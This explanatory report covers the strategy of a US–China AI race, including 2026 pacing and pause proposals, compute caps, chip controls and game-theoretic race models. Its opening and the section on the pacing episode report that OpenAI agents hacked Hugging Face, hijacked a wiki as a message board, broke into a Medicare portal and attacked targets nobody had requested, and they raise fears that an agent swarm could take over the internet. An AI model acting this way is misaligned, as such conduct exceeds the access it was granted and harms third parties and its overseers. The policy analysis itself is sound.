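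Parrack also questions whether going at full speed produces the fastest progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a private Medicare statistics portal in Australia. If a week of extra testing had a one-in-four chance of preventing a month-long pause, it would save at least as much time, on average, as it took. This evidence comes from one company in one bad year, and some of those setbacks might have happened at a slower pace too.

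### Compute caps and pauses

A cap on research compute is meant to slow developers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then limit the share used to make AI more capable. In their example, a company starts with that share at 64%. They roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

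On Parrack's figures, a cap that tight would turn an American lab's 3.5-fold lead in research compute into a slight deficit if Chinese labs kept spending 64% (3.5 × 15/64 = 0.82). On the square-root rule, the American lab's research would then go about 10% slower than its rival's, so it would lose a month of its lead roughly every eleven months. The slowdown measured by ε is larger, because ε compares the capped speed with full speed, at which the lead might have grown.

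A full pause shortens the American lead by a month for every month it lasts, less whatever time Chinese developers lose by having no new American models to copy. The current lead would cover a pause of six to nine months. The AI Futures Project wants a pause anyway. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the risk will become very small only after many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China. A pause would give more time and show that Washington was serious. If the talks failed and China raced on, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Most of the delay under this plan would therefore come from the time spent negotiating.

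### The pacing episode of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Pacing means developing frontier AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

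Under the plan, as Bauschard summarises it, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei therefore asked the US government to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He wrote that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but the lead is only six to nine months. The United States could therefore get the full benefit only if China slowed down too or chip controls made the lead much longer.

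The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal within a day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had come out against slowing down two days earlier (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026). Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agreed that racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning. Leavy (*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, 2026) sided with President Trump in opposing the proposal.

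Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wants to dominate AI. Stan also reports a complaint by the policy observer Xiang Ligang that Amodei wanted both cooperation from China and restrictions on it. Chip controls slow China, so the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down, but the controls may also make China less willing to agree to a slowdown.

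On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for American legislation and again rejected a pause, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than a year.

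Lifland replied the next day that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can start the training run with better methods than it would have had in November. The delay for the United States is even smaller if another American company would have got there first. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and the estimate for the training delay doesn't include that.

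Amodei's less prominent proposal would slow development more. He wants to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland expects this to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Those figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in force throughout.

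In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and supports the three export-control bills Amodei endorses.

### From weeks of delay to a change in q

A delay raises the home state's chance of losing the race by the probability that it would otherwise have won by less than the length of the delay.

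Suppose the best guess is that the United States will finish 7.5 months ahead, the middle of Wang's range, with a standard deviation of nine months because so much could change. If the margin follows a bell curve, the United States finishes first about 80% of the time, as in the worked example. A delay of d months moves the whole curve, so that

q = Φ((lead − d) / 9)

where the lead is in months and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses the AI Futures Project's estimates of delay, taking full automation of AI research as the finishing line for the waiting periods. It assumes that every American developer follows the measure and that China keeps to its own schedule. Each cell gives the fall in the chance of being first, in percentage points.

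| Measure and delay | Level with China (q = 50%) | 7.5 months ahead (q = 80%) | 18 months ahead (q = 98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay (2.5 days) | 0.4 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| 14-day waiting period (2 weeks) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 60–90-day waiting period (2 months) | 8.8 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| 15% cap on research compute (1 year) | 41 | 49 | 23 |

A short delay reduces a country's chance of winning most when the two countries are level, because many races then end in a near tie. With an 18-month lead, a narrow win is unlikely, so a two-month delay hardly matters. A year's delay reduces the chance most when the lead is 7.5 months, because it turns a likely win into a likely loss. The chance falls less for a country that is only level, because it was lower to begin with.

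With L/D at 0.3 and the United States' lead at its current size, the measure in the worked example would be worth adopting if it delayed the United States by less than about 27 days. That limit falls to 12 days if the countries are level and rises to almost four months if the United States is 18 months ahead. The 60–90-day waiting period exceeds the 27-day limit, so to justify the delay it would have to lower the home state's 10% risk of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points, instead of the one point in the example. A unilateral compute cap would not be worth adopting at today's lead even if it removed the entire 10% risk.

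These estimates are too high if China slows down when the United States does. If half of every American delay also delays China, because China copies American work, the two-month delay shortens the American lead by only one month. Its estimated effect at today's lead then falls from 6.8 points to 3.3.

Under Amodei's condition, the United States can slow down without loss until its lead runs out. But nobody knows how long the lead is, so even a one-week delay lowers the chance of staying ahead. A delay of the full 7.5 months would lower q from 80% to 50%. With a 10% risk of catastrophe in both countries and L/D at 0.3, that delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all the risk at home. With a 30% risk in both, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the home risk by more than about 12.5 percentage points.

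### What would overturn the low estimates

Parrack considers three ways the compute argument might fail: China could pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls could fail, or the United States could lose its lead by accident.

It would be a serious problem if China pooled its compute, because the American advantage is nine to one between countries but only 3.5 to one between labs. Parrack writes that if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier lab could match that with a small fraction of its own. This looks optimistic, because even for that fraction to be a quarter, each lab would need twice as much compute as all of China. The United States has enough for only four labs of that size, with little left for anyone else. If the biggest American lab has a fifth of the national total, it has 1.8 times as much compute as all of China, but if it has a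 tenth, it has slightly less than a fully pooled Chinese project would. American companies could pool their compute in response, but Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support.

Failed export controls would do more damage. If the national ratio of American to Chinese compute fell from nine to two, and the ratio between labs fell in proportion, an American lab would have about 80% as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and no room to slow down. The two-to-one projection that Alexander cites is for chips added in a single year, so China would take longer to catch up in total compute.

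Some supporters of selling chips to China argue that the sales keep it from developing its own. Alexander answers that China would buy American chips and still develop its own, because it doesn't want to depend on any foreign power. Enforcement is also weak. Alexander writes that the US agency responsible for stopping chip smuggling has only about $50 million a year for its work on chips. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) says that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, although Huang testified that Nvidia broke no trade laws. The $10 billion is more than half of what Alibaba plans to invest in AI in an average year.

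The Commerce Department has since issued a rule on remote access, aimed at Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in other countries instead of importing them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a US choice between strict enforcement and making deals with China, and predicts something in between. If the US government trades away its chip controls, it should therefore also raise its estimate of ε for every other safety measure.

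If the United States lost its lead by accident, its compute would help it recover. With Parrack's research advantage of 1.9 to one, an American lab could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But that ratio assumes that both sides have equally capable AI, and a Chinese lab that had pulled ahead would have better AI doing its research. Parrack also points out that if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. Those extra workers would lower L by reducing the harm from a narrow Chinese lead. They would help much less if a Chinese lab kept its best model secret and Washington kept setting its pace by the weaker model it could see.

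## One-shot models of an AI race between two states

The formula has so far treated China's pace and level of care as fixed numbers. In a race model, both states choose their own, each guessing what the other will do. In the simplest kind, a one-shot model, they choose once and at the same time.

Disagreements about one-shot models are usually about which of two games the race resembles. In both games, each state can race or show restraint. The table gives the home state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

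| Home state | Rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Shows restraint | 4 | 3 |
| Shows restraint | Shows restraint | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Shows restraint | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the home state does better by racing whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, though both could have had 3. The stag hunt swaps the two highest payoffs, and the home state now does best by copying its rival. That gives two Nash equilibria, sets of choices from which neither state gains by changing its own choice alone. Both states may show restraint, or both may race because each expects the other to. (The name comes from hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch rabbits alone.)

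*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agreement needs penalties because each side would gain by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side only has to be confident that the other is keeping the agreement. They argue that if superintelligence is decisive enough to be worth racing for, the race is also dangerous enough to avoid, since it could bring war, loss of control or the undermining of liberal democracy. But a more decisive advantage also makes losing the race worse, so which model fits depends on how the harm from losing compares with the harm from the race itself.

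### Trading safety for speed

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. In this report's terms, D is 1 and L is e, so enmity is L/D.

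Suppose there are two states and neither knows how capable either of them is. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. Each state wins half the time. If one of them lowers s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But its AI also becomes riskier in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when s·e/μ = 1/2, which gives

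s = μ / (2e), up to a maximum of 1

When μ = 0.5, dropping all precautions is worth twice as much as the whole range of capability. Both states take full precautions as long as L/D is 0.25 or less. The risk of catastrophe is 17% when L/D is 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 75% at 1. Anything that makes losing less bad, such as a credible promise to share the technology, therefore makes both states more careful.

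One state's carelessness also makes the other less careful. With L/D at 0.3, both choose a safety level of 83%. If the rival drops to 73%, the home state's best reply is to drop to about 75%, because losing to a careless rival is worse than losing to a careful one. If the rival instead becomes ten points safer, the home state's best reply is to become almost nine points safer. Extra competitors increase the risk, since each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. With L/D still at 0.3, going from two states to five raises the risk from 17% to 67%.

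The model's most surprising result is about information. The table shows the risk of catastrophe for two states with μ at 0.5.

| L/D | Neither knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 74% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

When each state knows only its own capability, a weak state knows it will probably lose. Its own safety level matters only if it wins, so it has little reason to avoid risk and drops almost all precautions. A slightly stronger state has to drop nearly as many to stay ahead of it, and so on up the scale of capability.

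When both capabilities are public, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. The laggard can still win by setting its safety level just over Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning this way is worth s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s·(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so if the leader is any more careful than this, the laggard does better by overtaking it. The leader can take full precautions only if its lead is at least L/D. If L/D is 0.3, a lead of 0.15 allows a safety level of only 50%.

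In this model, the risk is always lowest when neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the parameter values. When L/D is 1 and μ is 2, so that capability matters much more than corner-cutting, the risk is 42% if both states know both capabilities and 33% if each knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a weaker state sometimes wins. Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding and usually makes the race safer. It also changes the result about information. States that know each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and relax. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities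 is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads almost always decide the race.

One historical example is the Manhattan Project, which continued partly because nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. By the same logic, tests that put Chinese models eight months behind should make the race safer, unless an eight-month lead is too small to discourage anyone.

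### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Abraham and colleagues reduce each country's decision to two options: developing AGI at a baseline pace or accelerating at the expense of safety. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below 50%. A and B are again the payoffs for coming first and second. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected loss from a catastrophe.

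If the rival stays at the baseline, the home state gets 0.5A + 0.5B by doing the same and (1 − x)A + xB − c by accelerating. Accelerating is better if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival accelerates, the home state bears c whatever it does. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too, which is positive as long as being first is worth more than being second. So when the condition holds, accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger than the left side, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

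Suppose A is 100, B is 70 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 0.3 × 30 = 9. If c is 5 and the rival holds back, the home state gets 89 by accelerating and 85 by holding back. If the rival accelerates, the home state gets 80 by accelerating and 71 by holding back. Both states therefore accelerate and get 80, five less than if both had held back. If c is 15, accelerating against a rival that holds back yields only 79, so it is stable for both states to hold back and get 85. It is also stable for both to accelerate and get 70, because a state that holds back alone gets 61.

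A − B corresponds to L. If acceleration adds a catastrophe risk of r, then c is roughly r × D, and the condition becomes L/D > r/(0.5 − x). With r at 10% and x at 0.2, the threshold for L/D is about a third. Someone who doubts that a lead would bring dominance, and puts L/D near 0.1, should see a stag hunt, while someone who puts it at 0.6 should see a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about which game the race resembles may come from different estimates of L.

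The model is too pessimistic about holding back alone. It counts the full c as soon as one country accelerates, even if the careful country then wins, so in the model, holding back while a rival accelerates never makes anyone safer. If a careful winner avoided the catastrophe, holding back alone would prevent it in a fifth of cases in this example.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. With c at 5, breaking mutual restraint gains a country 9 − 5 = 4 if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of that is 10%, restraint is stable as long as each round of baseline development earns at least 0.44 more than accelerating alone. But accelerating may well earn more before AGI arrives, since better models sell better. Even then, a threat to accelerate permanently after any breach can sustain an agreement if AGI is unlikely in any one round, joint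 restraint earns more than joint racing, and each country can notice a breach.

### Pausing beside a rival and pausing alone

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state either races at a 15% risk of catastrophe or pauses at none, and pausing costs it speed. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72), where

B = (1 − s) / σ

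and σ measures technological uncertainty. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5-fold. Two level states each have a 50% chance if they make the same choice. If one races and the other pauses, their chances are 82% and 18%.

When a state is level with a rival that is pausing, racing lowers the state's chance of losing by 32 percentage points. But racing also carries a 15% risk in the 82% of cases where the state wins, for an overall risk of 12.3%. Pausing is therefore better if 0.123·D is greater than 0.32·L, which means L/D is below about 0.39. This requires C, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of a safe win, to be at least about 1.6 if the winner takes everything (W = 1).

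Pausing against a racing rival is much harder to justify. The rival then wins 82% of the time, still with a 15% risk of catastrophe when it does, so the total risk falls only from 15% to 12.3%, while the chance that the rival wins safely rises from 42.5% to 69.5%. Pausing is worthwhile only if L/D is below about 0.10, or equivalently if C is at least about 8.9.

The thresholds shift when one state is ahead. Here the frontrunner wins 80% of the time if both states make the same choice. Each cell gives the highest L/D at which the state pauses and, in brackets, the lowest C at which it pauses when W = 1.

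| | Level | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | 0.39 (1.6) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.24 (3.1) |
| Pauses even if the rival races | 0.10 (8.9) | 0.25 (2.9) | 0.06 (14.8) |

The frontrunner needs less fear of catastrophe to pause than the laggard does, because it has less to gain from racing. If the other state pauses, racing raises the frontrunner's chance of winning from 80% to 95% and the laggard's from 20% to 53%. The frontrunner also bears more of the risk it creates, because a state's AI is dangerous only if that state wins, and the frontrunner usually does. In the formulas, the value of 1 + C that each state needs in order to pause is proportional to its own chance of losing.

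Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. Trust is the stag hunt, in which both will pause if each expects the other to. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard races. When neither state is ahead and both have the same L/D, the result is Safe Harmony if L/D is below 0.10, Trust if it is between 0.10 and 0.39, and Preemption if it is higher.

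When one state is clearly ahead, the laggard usually decides the outcome. If L/D is 0.3 for both, as in the worked example, the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race, so both race. If American officials put L/D at 0.1 and Chinese officials put it at 0.4, the result is Subversion. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races to deploy risky technology, similarly finds that a very hostile laggard that is close behind cuts corners to get ahead, while a weaker or less hostile one waits until it has caught up.

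In this model, a large enough C always produces a pause, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the threshold for deploying AGI does not depend on how bad the disaster would be.

A model that allows only a full race or a full pause makes unilateral safety look worse than it is. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option, and their formulas show how much difference it would make. At an L/D of 0.10, a state level with a racing rival does equally well by racing or pausing. It would do better by staying in the race and cutting its own risk from 15% to about 8.5%. Some reduction in risk is worthwhile as long as L/D is below about 0.24, more than twice the threshold for a complete pause. A government can therefore be right to refuse a unilateral pause and still be spending too little on safety.

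### How the assumed risk changes the thresholds

The 15% figure is poorly supported. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster this large, and older surveys in which the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Neither result implies 15%. Gan uses 75% and 25% as illustrative risks for AI development at full speed.

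It also matters why the risk is high. In the model, a state that takes more risk gains more speed, because B equals the risk divided by σ. That makes sense if the risk comes from skipped precautions. If the risk is high because the technology is more dangerous than people thought, a racing state gains no extra speed from it. The table covers both cases for level states. The first number in each cell is the highest L/D at which a state pauses if its rival pauses, and the second is the highest at which it pauses if its rival races. L/D cannot exceed 1 in this model.

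| Risk from racing | More risk brings more speed | Speed gain stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.03 |
| 15% | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.39, 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.54, 0.06 | 0.64, 0.19 |
| 75% | 1, 0.003 | 1, 1 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause more attractive, whether rivals are taking more chances to go faster or the technology itself is more dangerous. In the first case, a state that pauses alone falls too far behind to catch up. In the second, pausing alone becomes easier to justify, and at a 75% risk it is better than racing even for a state that considers a rival's dominance as bad as extinction.

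The thresholds are also sensitive to σ. Doubling it to 0.2, with the risk back at 15%, raises them to 0.57 and 0.32, so a state that is level with its rival and has L/D at 0.3 would pause even if the rival raced. σ measures how much luck decides who wins, much like the luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

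Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising. They point to expert warnings, new government safety institutes and polls, including one in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. This evidence is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, not how bad it would be. In their model, a higher C always favours pausing, but a higher probability of catastrophe can make a state less willing to pause alone.

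### When a mutual pause means that nobody builds

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, starts from a different idea of a pause. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. Let G be what a state gains from winning safely, K what it loses in a catastrophe, and r the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. A state that builds while its rival pauses can expect

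(1 − r)·G − r·K

Pausing is better when this is negative, which happens once r exceeds

G / (G + K)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below this crossover, and a stag hunt when it is above. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1%. The essay is partly a reply to a social media post by Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is far above 50%. By this formula, the crossover is 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

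A ratio of nine to one may be too high for a government that counts only its own living citizens. On the earlier figures, doubling an American's consumption is worth about $2.2 million and the person's life is worth $10 million, so the crossover is 2.2/12.2, or 18%. A commenter on the essay adds that superintelligence might save people from dying of old age. If that made the gain from a safe win equal to the loss from a catastrophe, the crossover would be 50%. The author replies that government officials are not thinking about life extension yet.

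The loss from losing the race does not appear in the essay's crossover, but it matters in Roussel and colleagues' model, where L/D decides whether a state will keep to a mutual pause. The difference arises because the two models define a pause differently. In the essay, nobody builds superintelligence during a pause, so a state that keeps to the agreement runs no risk of ending up behind, and fear of losing gives it no reason to break the agreement. Breaking it brings only a gamble between winning and doom. In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody still builds superintelligence during a pause, only more safely. A state level with its rival still loses half the time if it keeps to the pause, and racing would reduce that to 18%, so fear of losing is a reason to break the agreement.

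An indefinite ban fits the essay's model, provided both sides expect it to last, but many proposals are temporary. Gan describes an AI Futures Project plan for the United States and China to pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country would care who was ahead in 2040, so L would count again.

At very low risk, there may be no dilemma. The essay assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is instead only 0.3 times as bad as winning is good, and doom is still nine times as bad, two evenly matched states prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when the risk is below about 4%. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is between 4% and 10%.

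Even above the crossover, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Here the fear of losing matters in the essay's model too, because it affects how confident a state must be that its rival is really pausing. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, losing is as bad as winning is good, and the risk is 20%, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 62%. Just above the crossover, at a risk of 12%, the threshold is about 81% even if losing is only as bad as winning is good.

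Ash and Aschenbrenner doubt that governments could be that sure. Ash worries that a rival could build superintelligence in secret and switch it on before anyone could respond. Aschenbrenner, in a passage the essay quotes, thinks any arms-control agreement would be very unstable because a country could break out of it too easily. The essay concedes that verification is the hard part. Its formula gives the risk at which an agreement becomes worth keeping, but a one-shot model leaves no time to discover a breach and respond.

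## Models in which rivals choose their speed over time

Real governments can watch each other and change course during a race. Two recent models allow for this and reach nearly opposite conclusions. In one, the race does not slow when the potential catastrophe is worse, while in the other, a high enough risk makes the frontrunner slow down even if its rival never will.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow anyone down

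In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan imagines two states that could each deploy AGI and must decide when to do it. AGI becomes safer the longer they spend on safety research, but the first to deploy ends the game. Write V for the prize, I for the cost of deploying, r for the chance of catastrophe at the time of deployment, and K for what each state loses in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

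first to deploy: (1 − r)·V − r·K − I

second: −r·K

r·K appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever (1 − r)·V is greater than I, however large K is.

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and the loss from a catastrophe, K, is 900. A state that goes first can expect 80 − 180 − 10 = −110, while one that lets its rival go first can expect −180. It therefore deploys, although it would be better off if nobody did. If K doubles, the payoffs become −290 and −360, and going first is still better by 70.

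Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, a state deploys once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only once the prize exceeds 237.5. If K doubles, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 462.5. So a worse catastrophe doesn't change the prize at which states deploy, but it means more of their deployments have a negative expected value. Even the upper limit is too low for the two states together, because each ignores the other's losses. At the original K, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the prize reached 462.5.

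Only the size of the catastrophe cancels out. A higher probability of catastrophe makes states a little more cautious, because the winner collects the prize only if its AI is safe. Raising that probability from 20% to 50% raises the lower limit from 12.5 to 20.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike normally gets peace, so the harm from nuclear war counts only against striking, and a more destructive war makes a strike less attractive. In Tan's AGI race, a state that holds back gets not peace but its rival's AGI, with all the risks that AGI carries.

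The cancellation is exact only if both states' AI is equally risky. If a state puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20%, it gains another 0.1 × K, or 90, by going first. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". A worse catastrophe then gives the state more reason to hurry. This is one reason Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, since each side might conclude that it had to beat a rival it saw as careless. But the premium can also be negative. A state that put its own risk at 20% and thought its rival's AI was about eight percentage points safer would rather let the rival win.

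### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs as they are, and proposes two ways to change them.

One is liability, where a developer would deposit money before deploying AGI and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the first to deploy would face this penalty, so it doesn't cancel out. By Tan's formula, the deposit has to be 2K, or 1,800 in the example, to make a state wait as long as the planner would. Tan admits that nobody could post that much, but smaller deposits would still help.

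The formula seems to overstate the deposit required, because it counts the deposit as lost only if a catastrophe happens. Under the proposal, anyone who deploys without a certificate is certain to lose it, so a deposit of r × 2K, or 360, would be enough. That is still more than three times the prize. A government could impose such a rule on its own companies, but no regulator could collect from both the United States and China.

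The other remedy is a treaty that guarantees the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a quarter share raises the point at which states deploy from 12.5 to 25, still far below the planner's 462.5. Matching the planner requires giving the loser 48.6%. The share must be nearly equal because nothing else in the model rewards waiting, so even a small advantage from being first makes states hurry. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, both states took full precautions once L/D fell to 0.25.

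A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would also have to keep its promise to share, which nobody could enforce. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a form of sharing that starts earlier. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides can have reason to keep this bargain without outside enforcement. But if pre-eminence is very valuable, the bargain prevents a race only when the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

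In Tan's model, monitoring would help for part of the race. A leader that can see its rival is years from AGI has time to wait. Near the end, however, a laggard that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

### Slowing down to let safety catch up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two AI companies would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and each can see how capable the other's AI is. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.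 The chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) usually rises, and never falls, as the more capable AI gets further above the threshold.

A company's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where β is smaller than α. If both companies pace along the threshold instead of racing, each company's profit growth falls by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows down, its profit growth falls by more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits as much as before.

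Those two amounts divide the possible outcomes into three regions. The effective hazard in the table is the constant hazard that would make a race as damaging as the changing hazard does.

| Effective hazard | What the companies can do in equilibrium | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two | Race or pace, depending on what each expects | 0.5 to 1 |
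| Above (1 − g)α | Pace; racing by both at all times is no longer stable | Above 1 |

The middle region resembles a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one company has a small lead. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then paces too, both stay safe. If the rival never stops racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing throughout. Slowing down alone reduces its earnings by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep the race going.

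When the hazard is above the upper limit, the leader gains by slowing down for a time even against a rival that always races. The danger depends only on the more capable company, so a leader that stays at the threshold removes the danger for both until the rival catches up.

The leader can lose its whole lead by pacing, because the follower keeps racing until they are level. Pacing also has to start early enough, because a system already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause. If safety is too far behind, the leader does better to race forever than to wait for safety to catch up.

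Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a racing company then gains less over one that follows the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limits fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. With a constant hazard of 0.3, companies that could only race at the lower g can pace at the higher one. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the maximum speed of AI progress.

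Fudenberg and Koh model companies, and say only that their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. The companies in their model care about lost profits, not deaths, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting losses to society would make pacing easier. A government that counts its citizens' lives should therefore be more willing to slow down than a company facing the same hazard. However, the race in their model has no finish line. A company that falls behind earns less but stays in business, whereas a government that fears a rival's permanent dominance has more to lose by slowing down.

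### Threats, secrecy and what rivals know

In the middle region, companies can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, as countries can in the repeated game by Abraham and colleagues. If the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, this works whenever both companies prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-shot game between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage, and finds that repeating it makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation may become possible once Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

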